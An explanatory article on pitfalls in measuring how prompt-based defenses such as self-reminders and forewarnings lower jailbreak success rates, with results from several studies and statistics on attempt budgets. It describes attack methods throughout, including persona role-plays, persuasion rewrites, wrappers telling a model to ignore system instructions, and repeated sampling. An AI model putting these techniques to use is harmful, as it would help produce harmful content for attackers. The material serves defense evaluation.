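# Pitfalls in measuring how much prompt-based defenses reduce jailbreak success

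## Reminders, forewarnings and the attack success rate

A jailbreak is an input built to make a language model comply with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for things like scam emails or malicious software, so a plain request usually fails, but the same request can succeed when someone wraps it in a role-play, encodes it in a cipher or surrounds it with a persuasive story. A prompt-based defense is an easy countermeasure that adds text to the model's input, such as a reminder to behave responsibly or a warning that the user may try to persuade the model to comply. Researchers usually attribute any fall they observe in the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests or of attack attempts that succeed, to the defense.

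### How added text can work as a defense

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token depends on everything already in the input. In a deployed chatbot, the company that runs the service (the deployer) writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that applies to every conversation, and the user writes the message. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024) explain in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* that the tokens of the system prompt and the user's message form one string, and that the model samples its response from a probability distribution that depends on the whole string. In a longer conversation, the string also includes every earlier message and answer.

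A deployer can change a model's behavior without changing its weights, the numbers fixed by training. Adding a few sentences to the prompt makes the model more likely to refuse, but it may still comply, so the effect of such a defense is a change in how often attacks succeed.

*PrimeGuard* (Manczak, Zemour and colleagues, 2024) sorts safety measures by whether they act during training, while the model generates its response, or afterwards, when a separate system checks the output. Prompt-based defenses act during generation, and a deployer can combine them with the other two kinds. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) groups reminders with paraphrasing and retokenization (splitting the text into unusual tokens) as prompt-level defenses. However, paraphrasing rewrites the attack, while a reminder adds text next to the user's words without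 changing them.

### The main kinds

Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known reminder in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* and reported that it cut the ASR on ChatGPT from 67.21% to 19.34%. They borrowed the idea from psychology, where people use self-reminders to keep to an intended behavior. The reminder is about forty words long and surrounds the user's message. It begins with "You should be a responsible ChatGPT and should not generate harmful or misleading content!" and repeats nearly the same sentence after the message. Anyone who can send text to a model can use it, even without access to the model's internals.

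A forewarning addresses the attacker's method instead of the model's duties. In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) built an attack that rewrites harmful requests with persuasion techniques from social science. They tried to counter it with a single sentence in the system prompt that describes the model as a helpful assistant that is "not easily persuaded" and knows right from wrong.

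A deployer can also show the model examples of refusals. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, place one or two invented exchanges before the user's message, each a harmful request followed by a refusal. The method relies on in-context learning, the tendency of language models to continue a pattern from examples in the input. The examples don't have to be on the same topic as the user's request.

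Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, argued that a reminder stresses safety but leaves the model uncertain about which to prioritize when safety and helpfulness conflict. Their prompt therefore explicitly ranks safety above helpfulness. It then gives two worked examples, a harmless question with an answer and a harmful one with a refusal, and has the model write brief reasoning before each reply. The deployer can hide that reasoning from users.

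Intention analysis, the method of Zhang, Ding and colleagues, takes two turns. The model first states the essential intention of the user's message, with attention to safety, ethics and legality. It then receives a second instruction, to give a final answer in line with safety policy, while its statement of intention is still in the input. The rationale is that many jailbreaks hide a harmful question in an elaborate, innocent-looking scene, and that stating the question makes it explicit again.

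These methods date from 2023 and early 2024, when models were much weaker, but researchers still test them. In September 2026, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen defenses in *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, including all of these methods except the forewarning. Two months later, *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), which proposes a jailbreak detector for diffusion language models, used the 2023 reminder as a baseline. It kept the original wording, which addresses the model as "ChatGPT", although the model being tested was quite different.

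### From a list of requests to a percentage

Suppose a tester has 100 harmful requests. She puts each one inside a jailbreak, sends it to a chatbot that has no added defense, and gets a harmful answer to 60 of them. Then she adds a reminder, sends the same 100 inputs again, and gets a harmful answer to 20. The attack success rate (ASR) is 60% in the undefended arm of the test, which many papers label "vanilla", and 20% in the defended arm, which includes the reminder.

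Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, supply a notation for what she did. Write $P_i$ for the harmful request with number $i$, $\tau$ for the attack that transforms it, and $L$ for the model. Let $\phi$ stand for the model's configuration, which includes the system prompt. The judge $J$ looks at the response and returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure. With $n$ requests, one attack and one try each,

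$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i);\phi);\,P_i\big).$$

The defense is part of $\phi$, and in a clean comparison it is the only difference between the arms. The judge compares the response with the original request $P_i$, not with the jailbreak around it, because a response that plays along with the role-play but never gets to the harmful part has not served the attacker. Someone has to choose everything else in the formula.

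The tester needs a set of harmful requests that the attacks will try to get the model to fulfill. She can use all or part of a public list such as AdvBench, which has about 500 entries (Mia and colleagues used the first 50 for their attack tests). She can also have a language model write the requests, as Zeng and colleagues did when they generated 42, three for each of fourteen risk categories. Her choice determines the number of requests, the topics they cover and how blatant they are.

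**Attacks.** The attack suite is the collection of jailbreak methods used in the test. Zhang, Yang and colleagues crossed 50 jailbreak prompts with 20 questions to make 1,000 test inputs. Their suite ranged from handwritten role-plays to strings that a computer had optimized against a model. The tester chooses the mix of attacks and whether they take the defense into account. In the example they don't, because the tester reused the same 100 inputs in both arms. A replayed attack is one that somebody wrote or selected against the undefended model and then reused unchanged against the defended one. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker chose or optimized with the defense in place.

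Chat models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the same input can draw a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. The tester sets the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, the maximum response length, and the attempt budget, which is the number of tries each request gets before it counts as a failed attack. The tester also decides whether "no defense" means an empty system prompt or the one the service would ordinarily use.

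Measuring the attack success rate requires a success criterion, which defines a successful attack, and a judge, which applies that definition to every response. Mia and colleagues count a response as a success for the attacker if it gives meaningful help, such as working code or specific methods, and as a failure if it discusses the subject without anything a person could act on. The judge can be a human reader, a word list, a classifier or another language model. In one paper, Zhang, Ding and colleagues searched for stock refusal phrases on most of their data, but used GPT-3.5 to judge a set of jailbreaks whose responses were too complex for that method.

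**Aggregation.** The tester must now turn the ones and zeros into a rate. In the example every request got one try, so there is only one way to count. But suppose each of the 100 requests gets ten tries, and 60 requests yield a harmful answer exactly once and the other 40 never do. The ASR is then 60% if she counts requests and 6% if she counts attempts. Both figures are called ASR in the literature, so researchers have to state which one they report.

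If a defense lowers the attack success rate (ASR) from 60% to 20%, the absolute reduction is 40 percentage points. The relative reduction is that fall as a share of the undefended ASR, or 40 divided by 60, which is 67%. A defense that lowers the ASR from 6% to 2% has the same relative reduction but an absolute reduction of only 4 points.

A percent sign can mean either percentage points or a relative change. Zhang, Ding and colleagues report an average effect of "-48.2% attack success rate" for intention analysis. Their results for the eight models they tested average to an ASR of 50.6% without the defense and 2.4% with it, so the 48.2 is in percentage points, and the relative reduction is about 95%.

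### Refusing the wrong people

All 100 requests in the example are harmful, so the test cannot show whether a reminder also makes the chatbot refuse harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal. A chatbot that refused everything would score a perfect 0%. Measuring over-refusal requires a separate list of harmless requests that the model should answer.

Researchers usually measure over-refusal with benign requests that resemble harmful ones in wording or topic, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Mia and colleagues used 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a public test set of this type. Their over-refusal rate is the share of these prompts that the model refused fully or partially. Manczak and colleagues call the helpfulness that a deployer gives up for safety the "guardrail tax".

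### Why deployers look at this number

Chouldechova and colleagues observe that researchers routinely compare ASRs to claim that a mitigation has made a system safer. Deployers can use such claims to decide what to put in their system prompts. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, recommends measures including "hardened system prompts", input screening and safe handling of untrusted content from tools. A developer who follows that advice must still choose the wording of the prompt, and a published fall in ASR is the most obvious basis for that choice.

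The overhead of running these defenses is a minor consideration. Mia and colleagues measured it for each defense on XSTest with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-4B. Their table compares four prompt-based defenses with SmoothLLM, which randomly perturbs the user's input and tests how stable the response is.

| Defense | Total tokens, Llama | Response time, Llama (s) | Response time, Qwen (s) |
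|---|---|---|---|
| None | 298 | 13.64 | 72.44 |
| Reminder | 321 | 14.67 | 67.40 |
| Refusal examples | 506 | 13.27 | 79.31 |
| Safety ranked above helpfulness | 1,035 | 14.34 | 70.58 |
| Intention analysis | 198 | 15.74 | 164.92 |
| SmoothLLM | 372 | 59.31 | 824.84 |

The reminder added 23 tokens on Llama and about one second. The test ran inside an agent, a system in which the model can call tools, and the extra time came from running those tools rather than from the reminder itself. Tool time rose from 0.77 to 2.25 seconds, while the final answer took slightly less time than before. On Qwen, total time fell. Of the four defenses, only intention analysis added much time, and only on Qwen, where it more than doubled the wait. Its low token count on Llama probably doesn't show that it is more efficient, since refusals are short and a defense that refuses more often will use fewer tokens.

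A reminder costs almost nothing to run, so a deployer who reads that one cut the ASR from 60% to 20% has little reason to leave it out, unless it also drives away legitimate users. Mia and colleagues advise choosing a defense on security, usefulness to harmless users and running cost together, not on ASR alone. Because running cost is barely a concern for a reminder, the decision depends on the over-refusal rate, if it has been measured, and on how far the deployer can trust the reported 40-point drop in ASR.

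## Two published results and how they were obtained

How much a deployer can trust a 40-point drop in jailbreak success depends on how the researchers ran the test, and the tests in two early papers were very different. Xie and colleagues published their self-reminder results in December 2023. A month later, Zeng and colleagues described their persuasion attack and a one-sentence forewarning to defend against it. Newer models have long since surpassed the ones tested in both papers, so the percentages are now only of historical interest.

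### The self-reminder study

Xie and colleagues noticed that in many jailbreaks of early 2023, users told ChatGPT that it had entered a special mode or become a character without rules, and ChatGPT then behaved accordingly. They reasoned that if a user could talk the model into a harmful mode, a deployer could talk it into a responsible one, provided that the deployer's text surrounded the user's message. The reminder therefore has one part before the message and another after it.

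The attacks came from Jailbreak Chat, a public website that listed 76 jailbreak prompts. Xie and colleagues dropped two that needed manual editing for each new task. They tried the other 74 on ChatGPT without the reminder and kept the 58 that succeeded more than 20% of the time. Of these, 57 are role-plays that give the model a persona that doesn't have to follow the usual rules. Some prompts also add a fictional scenario (16) or tell the model to leave out ethical remarks (28).

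They combined each of the 58 prompts with ten malicious instructions, which made 580 test inputs. Some of the instructions ask for misinformation, such as fake news. Others, which the paper calls "toxic", ask for things like deceptive emails, malicious software and scams. The reminder blocked the toxic instructions more easily than the misinformation ones.

Every model received all 580 inputs five times in each arm, so each arm produced 2,900 responses per model. Xie and colleagues labeled the responses with two automatic checks, one based on a marker in the response and the other on a GPT classifier, and read those on which the two checks disagreed. The ASR is the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over the five runs.

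| Model | Undefended ASR | ASR with reminder | Absolute reduction (points) | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.21% | 19.34% | 47.87 | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 20.00% | 4.65% | 15.35 | 77% |
| Vicuna | 86.69% | 69.62% | 17.07 | 20% |
| Llama-2 | 14.17% | 4.97% | 9.20 | 65% |

For ChatGPT, the reminder reduced the number of successful attacks from about 1,950 to about 560. The averages varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.28 points for undefended ChatGPT, 0.37 with the reminder, and at most 2.25 for any model. The p-value (the chance of so large a fall if the reminder did nothing) was below 0.0001 for all four models. The standard deviations and p-values reflect variation between repeated runs on the same 580 inputs.

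The reminder lowered the attack success rate by a similar number of percentage points on GPT-4 and Vicuna, but it stopped three-quarters of the successful attacks on GPT-4 and only a fifth of those on Vicuna. Xie and colleagues think this is because Vicuna's developers fine-tuned it without much attention to human values, which left it with few values for the reminder to reinforce. The comparison with Llama-2 supports this explanation, since both models had 13 billion parameters and Vicuna was built on the original Llama. However, Vicuna is only one model, and the researchers didn't train a version with better values to test whether the reminder would then work.

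#### Changing the reminder

Xie and colleagues ran their remaining experiments only on ChatGPT. They first tested the opening and closing parts of the reminder separately. Each part worked less well than the two together, and the opening part protected better than the closing part. They suspect the opening part works better because many prompts in the training data begin with a description of who the model is.

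The reminder's tone made a small difference. A version that warned the model and one that praised it both worked, and the praising version did slightly better than the original. The researchers also asked ChatGPT to write five reminders. GPT-4 then revised the candidates for up to ten rounds, based on where each one failed on a separate set of 370 jailbreak inputs. All of the machine-written versions lowered the ASR, and the paper highlights the size of the final, optimized version's effect.

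#### Attacks aimed at the reminder

An attacker who knows about the reminder can try to get around it. Xie and colleagues designed two adaptive attacks that each wrap the jailbreak in text telling ChatGPT to disregard system instructions outside that text. They found the reminder "generally robust" to both, although the success rate depended on the wrapper's wording. Both wrappers were fixed texts, and the study did not include an attacker who keeps trying new wordings until one gets past the reminder.

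The reminder did much worse in a test on private data. Xie and colleagues checked whether an attacker could get ChatGPT to reveal 200 email addresses from the Enron emails, a public archive of the collapsed energy company's messages. Half, called "frequent" emails in the paper, were at Enron's domain, and half were at other domains. Asking for an address outright almost never worked, even without the reminder. A single-step jailbreak got ChatGPT to give an address for 62.60% of the frequent emails without the reminder and 21.00% with it.

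The reminder reduced the success rate of a multistep version of the attack from 93.20% to 80.00%. This is a relative reduction of 14%, compared with 66% for the single-step version. On the infrequent emails, the multistep rate fell from 88.60% to 78.60%. The multistep attack includes a fake acknowledgement in which the model appears to have already accepted its new role, and Xie and colleagues suggest that this weakens the reminder.

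An attack in this test counted as a success if ChatGPT revealed any address, correct or not. The paper reports correct addresses separately. For the multistep attack on frequent emails, the rate of correct addresses fell from 56.00% to 46.40%.

### The persuasion study

Zeng and colleagues focused more on the attack than the defense. They compiled 40 persuasion techniques from social science, including logical appeals, expert endorsements, compliments and threats, and had a fine-tuned language model rewrite harmful requests with each one. They first ran a broad scan of GPT-3.5 with their 42 generated requests to see which rewrites worked. They then trained a better rewriter on a sample of the successful ones and used it in a second, deeper test, which produced the study's headline ASRs.

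The second test used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, chosen to avoid the duplicates in the full list. For each request, the rewriter produced a prompt based on one technique and sent it to the target model. If the attack failed, the rewriter tried the next technique in a fresh conversation. One pass through all 40 techniques made up a "trial", and the attacker had up to ten trials per request. The attack therefore counted as successful on a request if any one of up to 400 prompts worked.

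GPT-4 judged the harmfulness of every response on a scale from 1 to 5, and Zeng and colleagues counted only a 5 as a jailbreak. They classed everything from 1 to 4 as a refusal, including responses that engaged with the request but lacked detailed harmful information.

After three trials, the attack had succeeded on 68% of requests for Llama-2, 86% for GPT-3.5 and 88% for GPT-4. After ten trials, the rates were 92%, 94% and 92%, or 46, 47 and 46 of the 50 requests. The rate for two early Claude models was 0% after three trials, and Zeng and colleagues left them out of the main defense tests because they were already robust.

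#### The forewarning and its rivals

Zeng and colleagues tried seven existing defenses, and the best of them still left the ASR on GPT-4 at 60%. They then built three of their own, which they call "adaptive defenses" because these were tailored to persuasion. The term is unrelated to adaptive attacks. One is the forewarning. The other two use a second language model to reduce the user's message to its core request before the target model receives it.

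The table compares them with the two strongest existing defenses. The last column gives GPT-4's score out of 10 on MT-bench, a test of general helpfulness.

| Defense | ASR, Llama-2 | ASR, GPT-3.5 | ASR, GPT-4 | Helpfulness, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Paraphrasing | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
| Retokenization | 24% | 62% | 76% | 8.75 |
| Forewarning | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
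| Summary by GPT-4 | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Summary by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

The forewarning worked best on GPT-3.5, where it reduced the number of requests that the attack could jailbreak from 47 to 6. On GPT-4, the number fell from 46 to 19. The fine-tuned summarizer blocked almost all attacks but lowered GPT-4's helpfulness score by more than two points, while the forewarning lowered it by about a tenth of a point. Zeng and colleagues recommend the forewarning for GPT-3.5 because of this trade-off, although the helpfulness scores in their table are for GPT-4.

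The researchers tested the seven existing defenses with persuasive prompts reused from the earlier test against undefended models. They report the forewarning's results alongside the results for those defenses, but describe no new round of persuasion against models that had the forewarning in place.

Zeng and colleagues also tried the forewarning on two attacks that don't rely on persuasion techniques. In PAIR, one language model repeatedly revises an attack prompt, and the forewarning cut its ASR from 54% to 14% on GPT-4 and from 42% to 0% on GPT-3.5. GCG appends a computer-optimized string to the prompt, and the forewarning cut its ASR from 86% to 0% on GPT-3.5. They take this as a hint that all these attacks may work by persuading the model.

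The system prompt may instead have helped because it also includes a statement that the model knows right from wrong, which is close to an ordinary reminder. The prompt is a rather indirect forewarning, since it contains no warning that the user may be up to something. Zeng and colleagues didn't test the two halves of the sentence separately, so their results show that the whole sentence helped, but not that the words about persuasion caused the improvement.

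In one example of the forewarning's effect, Zeng and colleagues used a persuasive prompt to ask GPT-4 for dangerous technical information. With the forewarning in place, GPT-4 acknowledged the user's concern, explained why the details could be dangerous and declined to give them. Zeng and colleagues note that this differed from GPT-4's usual one-line apology, and they suspect that the forewarning had not triggered the model's normal guardrail.

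### Later tests of the reminder

In September 2026, Mia and colleagues ran one of the most thorough recent tests of the reminder. They tried nine attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, with 50 requests per attack. GPT-5-mini judged the responses, and people verified its judgments. The average ASR was 34.00% without the reminder (153 of 450 attacks) and 6.44% with it (29 of 450). AutoDAN, which generates readable jailbreak prompts by trial and selection, was the strongest attack both with and without the reminder, and its ASR fell from 76% to 20%.

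The same paper has results for a 2026 model, Qwen3.5-4B, but only on harmful requests without a jailbreak. The model's ASR fell from 3.67% to 1.01%. This 72% relative reduction is almost the same as ChatGPT's in 2023, but with 200 requests it is a drop from about seven harmful answers to two.

Mia and colleagues also tested the reminder on attacks against agents, again with the Llama model. It cut the ASR from 17.31% to 5.77% for an attack that plants material in the agent's memory, and from 25.00% to 19.23% for one that evolves its jailbreak prompts automatically. An attack on the agent's planning succeeded 11.54% of the time both with and without the reminder.

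Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found less favorable results on plain harmful requests. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, they tested the reminder on five open models from 2024, using the unsafe prompts from XSTest, the public set that Mia and colleagues also used for Qwen. They measured how often each model failed to reject a prompt.

| Model | No defense | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.50% | 3.00% |
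| Mistral-7B | 28.00% | 27.78% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.09% | 21.00% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 31.50% | 33.50% |
| Qwen2-7B | 15.00% | 18.50% |

Only Llama clearly improved, and three of the models accepted slightly more harmful requests with the reminder than without it. Mia and colleagues also ran their Llama-3.1 model on the XSTest prompts and found an undefended ASR of 2.51%, about a third of the 7.50% that Zhang, Chen and their co-authors found. The two teams used different judges and different definitions of a successful attack. Mia and colleagues counted only responses that gave meaningful help, while Zhang, Chen and their co-authors counted every prompt the model did not refuse.

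*Voices Across Registers* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study for larger models. It tested eight models, including Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 290 harmful behaviors from two public benchmarks. Four automatic judges labeled each response, and an attack counted as successful if at least two judged it so. The paper's own attack, which hides the request in fiction written in a particular style, had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 73.1% without any defense, compared with 27.8% for six older attack templates.

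They then added two defenses, the reminder and SmoothLLM, and found that both removed a larger share of the older templates' successes than of the new attack's, which widened the ratio between them.

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that, of four defenses, the reminder reduced attack success rate the most. The comparison used a rule-based judge and covered two models chosen for their high attack success rates, and the paper calls the finding provisional.

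### Later evidence on forewarnings

Recent evidence on the forewarning is less direct. The persuasion attack is much less effective on some newer models. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, allowed the attack up to 80 queries for each of 100 harmful requests, with no defense in place. It succeeded on 94% of the requests with Llama-3 and 41% with GPT-4o, but only 3% with Claude Sonnet 4. Repeating the plain request within the same query limit succeeded on 9% with Claude Sonnet 4, slightly better than persuasion. A forewarning could have lowered the persuasion attack's success rate on that model by at most 3 percentage points.

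Two papers from 2025 tested warnings about persuasion in settings other than jailbreaking and got conflicting results. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, one model tries to persuade another. The researchers told the second model to examine the logic and evidence of the messages it received and to look for unsupported or purely rhetorical claims. With this instruction, several models were persuaded less often, including some that had been easy to sway.

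*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested a simpler instruction, which worked less well. A language model, Qwen 2.5 14B, graded math solutions, some of which contained persuasive language meant to raise the score. An instruction to ignore such language and focus on the solution partly reduced the effect of appeals to pity and consistency, but did not help against appeals to identity or reciprocity. Asking the grader to write out its reasoning tended to make it more susceptible, because it often included the persuasive language in its justification for the grade.

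The difference may come from the instructions, since one gives the model something to check and the other only tells it what to disregard, but the tasks and models also differ. Neither paper tests harmful requests. Their results help show whether a model can resist persuasion when told to, but not how many jailbreaks a forewarning would stop today.

### What the two studies fixed by choice

The self-reminder and persuasion studies both report a fall in ASR, but the researchers made different decisions at almost every step.

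| Decision | Self-reminder study | Persuasion study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | ChatGPT, GPT-4, Vicuna, Llama-2 | Llama-2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
| Harmful requests | 10 instructions, for misinformation or toxic content | 50 requests from AdvBench |
| Attacks | 58 public jailbreak prompts, each with over 20% success on undefended ChatGPT | Rewrites using 40 persuasion techniques, plus PAIR and GCG |
| Attacks adapted to the defense | Two fixed wrappers, in a separate test on ChatGPT | None described for the forewarning |
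| Attempts | Five runs of every prompt with every instruction | Up to 400 persuasive prompts per request, stopping at the first success |
| What the ASR counts | Attempts | Requests |
| Success criterion | A harmful response, yes or no | A harmfulness score of 5 out of 5 |
| Judge | Two automatic checks, with people settling disagreements | GPT-4 |
| Check on ordinary use | Standard language tasks, on ChatGPT | MT-bench, on GPT-4 |

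## What a fall in attack success estimates

The self-reminder cut the attack success rate (ASR) on GPT-3.5 by 48 percentage points, and the forewarning cut it by 82. These figures measure different things, so they don't show that the forewarning is the better defense. Xie and colleagues counted attempts, while Zeng and colleagues counted requests and treated a request as jailbroken if any one of up to 400 persuasive prompts worked. Chouldechova and colleagues give a way to decide whether two ASRs are comparable. Most of their examples compare attacks, but the reasoning also applies to the two arms of a defense test.

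### The quantity behind the percentage

A tester who gets harmful answers to 20 of 100 requests knows the attack success rate for those 100 requests. She usually wants to make a broader claim, such as that the reminder would protect the chatbot from similar requests next month. Statisticians call the broader quantity she wants to know the estimand, and the figure from her sample the estimate.

Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand by a success criterion, a goal distribution and a set of conditions. The success criterion, $s$, determines which responses count as successful attacks. The goal distribution, $\mathcal{D}$, is the population of harmful requests that the tester cares about, and her list should be a sample from it. The conditions cover the attacker's resources and constraints, such as access to the model and the number of tries. For one attack and one try, the estimand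 is

$$\alpha = \Pr_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,s(L(\tau(P);\phi);\,P)=1\,\big].$$

This is the earlier ASR formula with the whole population in place of the tester's list and the true criterion in place of the judge.

Two ASRs are comparable if their estimands match except for the thing under study, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and if each ASR is a valid measurement of its estimand. The second condition fails if, for instance, the judge makes more mistakes in one arm than in the other. A larger sample won't fix a failure of either condition. The tiny p-values in the self-reminder study rule out luck between repeated runs, but they don't show whether attempts on those 580 inputs are the right thing to count.

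Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on standard care. The comparison would be invalid if the researchers had counted survivors after two years in one group and after three in the other, however many patients took part. In a defense test, the reminder is the treatment and the undefended arm is the control group. Over-refusal is a side effect, and severe side effects can outweigh a better survival rate.

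Giving the defended and undefended arms different numbers of tries is like comparing two-year survival in one arm of a trial with three-year survival in the other. This may have happened in the persuasion study. The undefended rates came from the full search, but Zeng and colleagues don't describe a new search with the forewarning in place. If they tested the defended model only on prompts that had already worked, it got far fewer tries. Part of the fall would then have appeared without any defense, because a prompt that works once doesn't always work again.

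### How attempts add up

Suppose that each attempt on a request succeeds with probability $p$, and that one attempt has no influence on the next. A single attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so $K$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that succeeds on 1% of attempts. With 90 attempts per request, its success rate rises to about 60%, although the attack itself is no better.

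The same arithmetic changes how much a defense appears to help. Suppose a reminder cuts the success rate of each attempt from 20% to 5%, and all requests are equally difficult.

| Attempts per request | Undefended ASR | ASR with reminder | Absolute reduction (points) | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 5.0% | 15.0 | 75% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 22.6% | 44.6 | 66% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 40.1% | 49.1 | 55% |
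| 20 | 98.8% | 64.2% | 34.7 | 35% |
| 50 | 100.0% | 92.3% | 7.7 | 8% |

The relative reduction shrinks steadily as the attempt budget grows. The absolute reduction more than triples to a peak at nine attempts, then falls sharply. A researcher could truthfully report a fall of 15, 49 or 8 points for the same reminder on the same model, depending on the attempt budget.

With the reminder, an attacker needs four times as many attempts on average to get a harmful answer, 20 instead of five, even though the reminder looks almost useless at 50 attempts in the last row. These averages don't depend on the budget the tester chose.

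Some researchers use the opposite rule and count a jailbreak only if it succeeds on every attempt. With two attempts, the undefended rate in the example becomes 4% (20% of 20%) and the defended rate becomes 0.25%. This is a relative reduction of 94%, which makes the reminder look better than the single-attempt figures do.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested a rule of this kind with four attacks on five models, using only ten prompts. They reported that the ASR can drop by up to 30 points when a prompt has to succeed more than once, and their detailed results show falls of 12 to 24 points between one evaluation and ten. The falls disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so that it always gave the same verdict on the same response. They therefore attribute the decline entirely to randomness in the judge, which makes the decline weak evidence of how reliably a jailbreak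 works on the model.

#### One try against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a well-known comparison of attacks gave one attack far more tries than the other. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their method, which only changes how the model samples its answers, succeeded on 89% of requests with Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG, the attack that appends an optimized string. They generated one response per request for GCG. For their own method, they generated 392, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, and a scoring model picked the most harmful. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

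They then tested how much repeated sampling alone raises the success rate. They sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B and sampled 50 responses to each at a temperature of 2.0, which is unusually high. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. Chu and colleagues, who wrote the requests, had found a rate of 31% with one response to each plain request and 88% with the best of 17 jailbreak methods. The judges were not identical, and many of the 160 requests are barely harmful, so the 83% doesn't measure serious danger. It still shows that an attack with 50 tries should be compared with plain requests that also get 50 tries. Nguyen and colleagues, who ran a similar test with 100 responses per request, recommend the same control.

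#### Attacks under a shared budget

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, compared 11 attacks on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful behaviors. They gave each attack the same budget of calls, meaning responses generated by the target model. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP, which uses a language model to search through a tree of revised prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls. Best-of-N, which sends random variations of a request until one works, succeeded on 43.5%. At 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, with 96.0% to TAP's 91.5%.

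None of these models had a prompt-based defense, but the result affects defense tests too. A tester who can include only one of these two attacks would choose TAP if she compared them at five calls and Best-of-N if she compared them at 100. Some attacks barely depend on the budget. ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request and embeds it in another task, succeeded on an average of 98.7% of requests across five models and needed about four calls per request.

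### When some requests are harder than others

The table above treats all requests as equally difficult, which is rarely true. Suppose a reminder leaves an average success rate of 5% per attempt. If every request has a 5% chance, 50 attempts will break 92% of them. If 5% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the average is the same, but 50 attempts will still break only 5% of them. For a given average, differences in difficulty can only lower the share of requests broken below $1-(1-p)^K$.

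Most real cases fall between these extremes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each request its own success probability and assume that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, here called $a$ and $b$. For a large number of attempts $N$, the expected ASR is then approximately

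$$\text{ASR}(N) \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,N^{-a},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share of unbroken requests now shrinks as a power of $N$, much more slowly than the exponential $(1-p)^N$. The parameter $a$ sets the speed. It is small when many requests have a success probability close to zero, and those requests hold out for a long time. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) gives the same explanation for power laws in repeated sampling generally: each problem on its own follows an exponential, and the power law comes from the many problems with very low success rates.

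If the requests vary in difficulty, with $a=0.8$ and $b=3.2$ in the undefended arm and $a=0.2$ and $b=3.8$ in the defended one, the reminder still cuts the average from 20% to 5%. But at 50 attempts the rates are about 90% and 42%, compared with 100% and 92% if all requests were equally difficult. The relative reduction is 53% instead of 8%. These parameters are only an illustration, but they show that a tester needs the success rate of each request, as well as the two averages, to predict what a persistent attacker will achieve.

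Feng and colleagues estimate the parameters from a limited number of attempts and extrapolate. With 100 attempts per request, their best method predicted the ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found a reversal like the one in *Fair ASR*. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text variations did worse than a specially trained attack model at one attempt but better by 15 attempts.

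#### A prompt-based defense under 100 attempts

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, measured SAGE, a defense similar to the reminder, in both ways. SAGE wraps the user's request in an instruction to assess it before answering. They sent each of 100 harmful requests 100 times, disguised as a programming task, and compared SAGE with a separate classifier that screens requests before the model receives them.

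On Gemma-2-9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and the classifier stopped 95.6%, so SAGE let through about one twentieth as many. But over 100 attempts at each request, SAGE failed at least once on 12 of the 100 requests and the classifier on 10. The formula for equal difficulty predicts about 18 such requests for SAGE and 99 for the classifier. The classifier's failures were evidently concentrated on a few requests that repeatedly got through, while SAGE's rarer failures were more spread out.

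Another defense in the study, SemanticSmooth, paraphrases the request several times and takes a vote. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the success rate of single attempts from 50% to 33%, but over 100 attempts it prevented jailbreaks on only two of 100 requests. On Gemma, it prevented them on 43.

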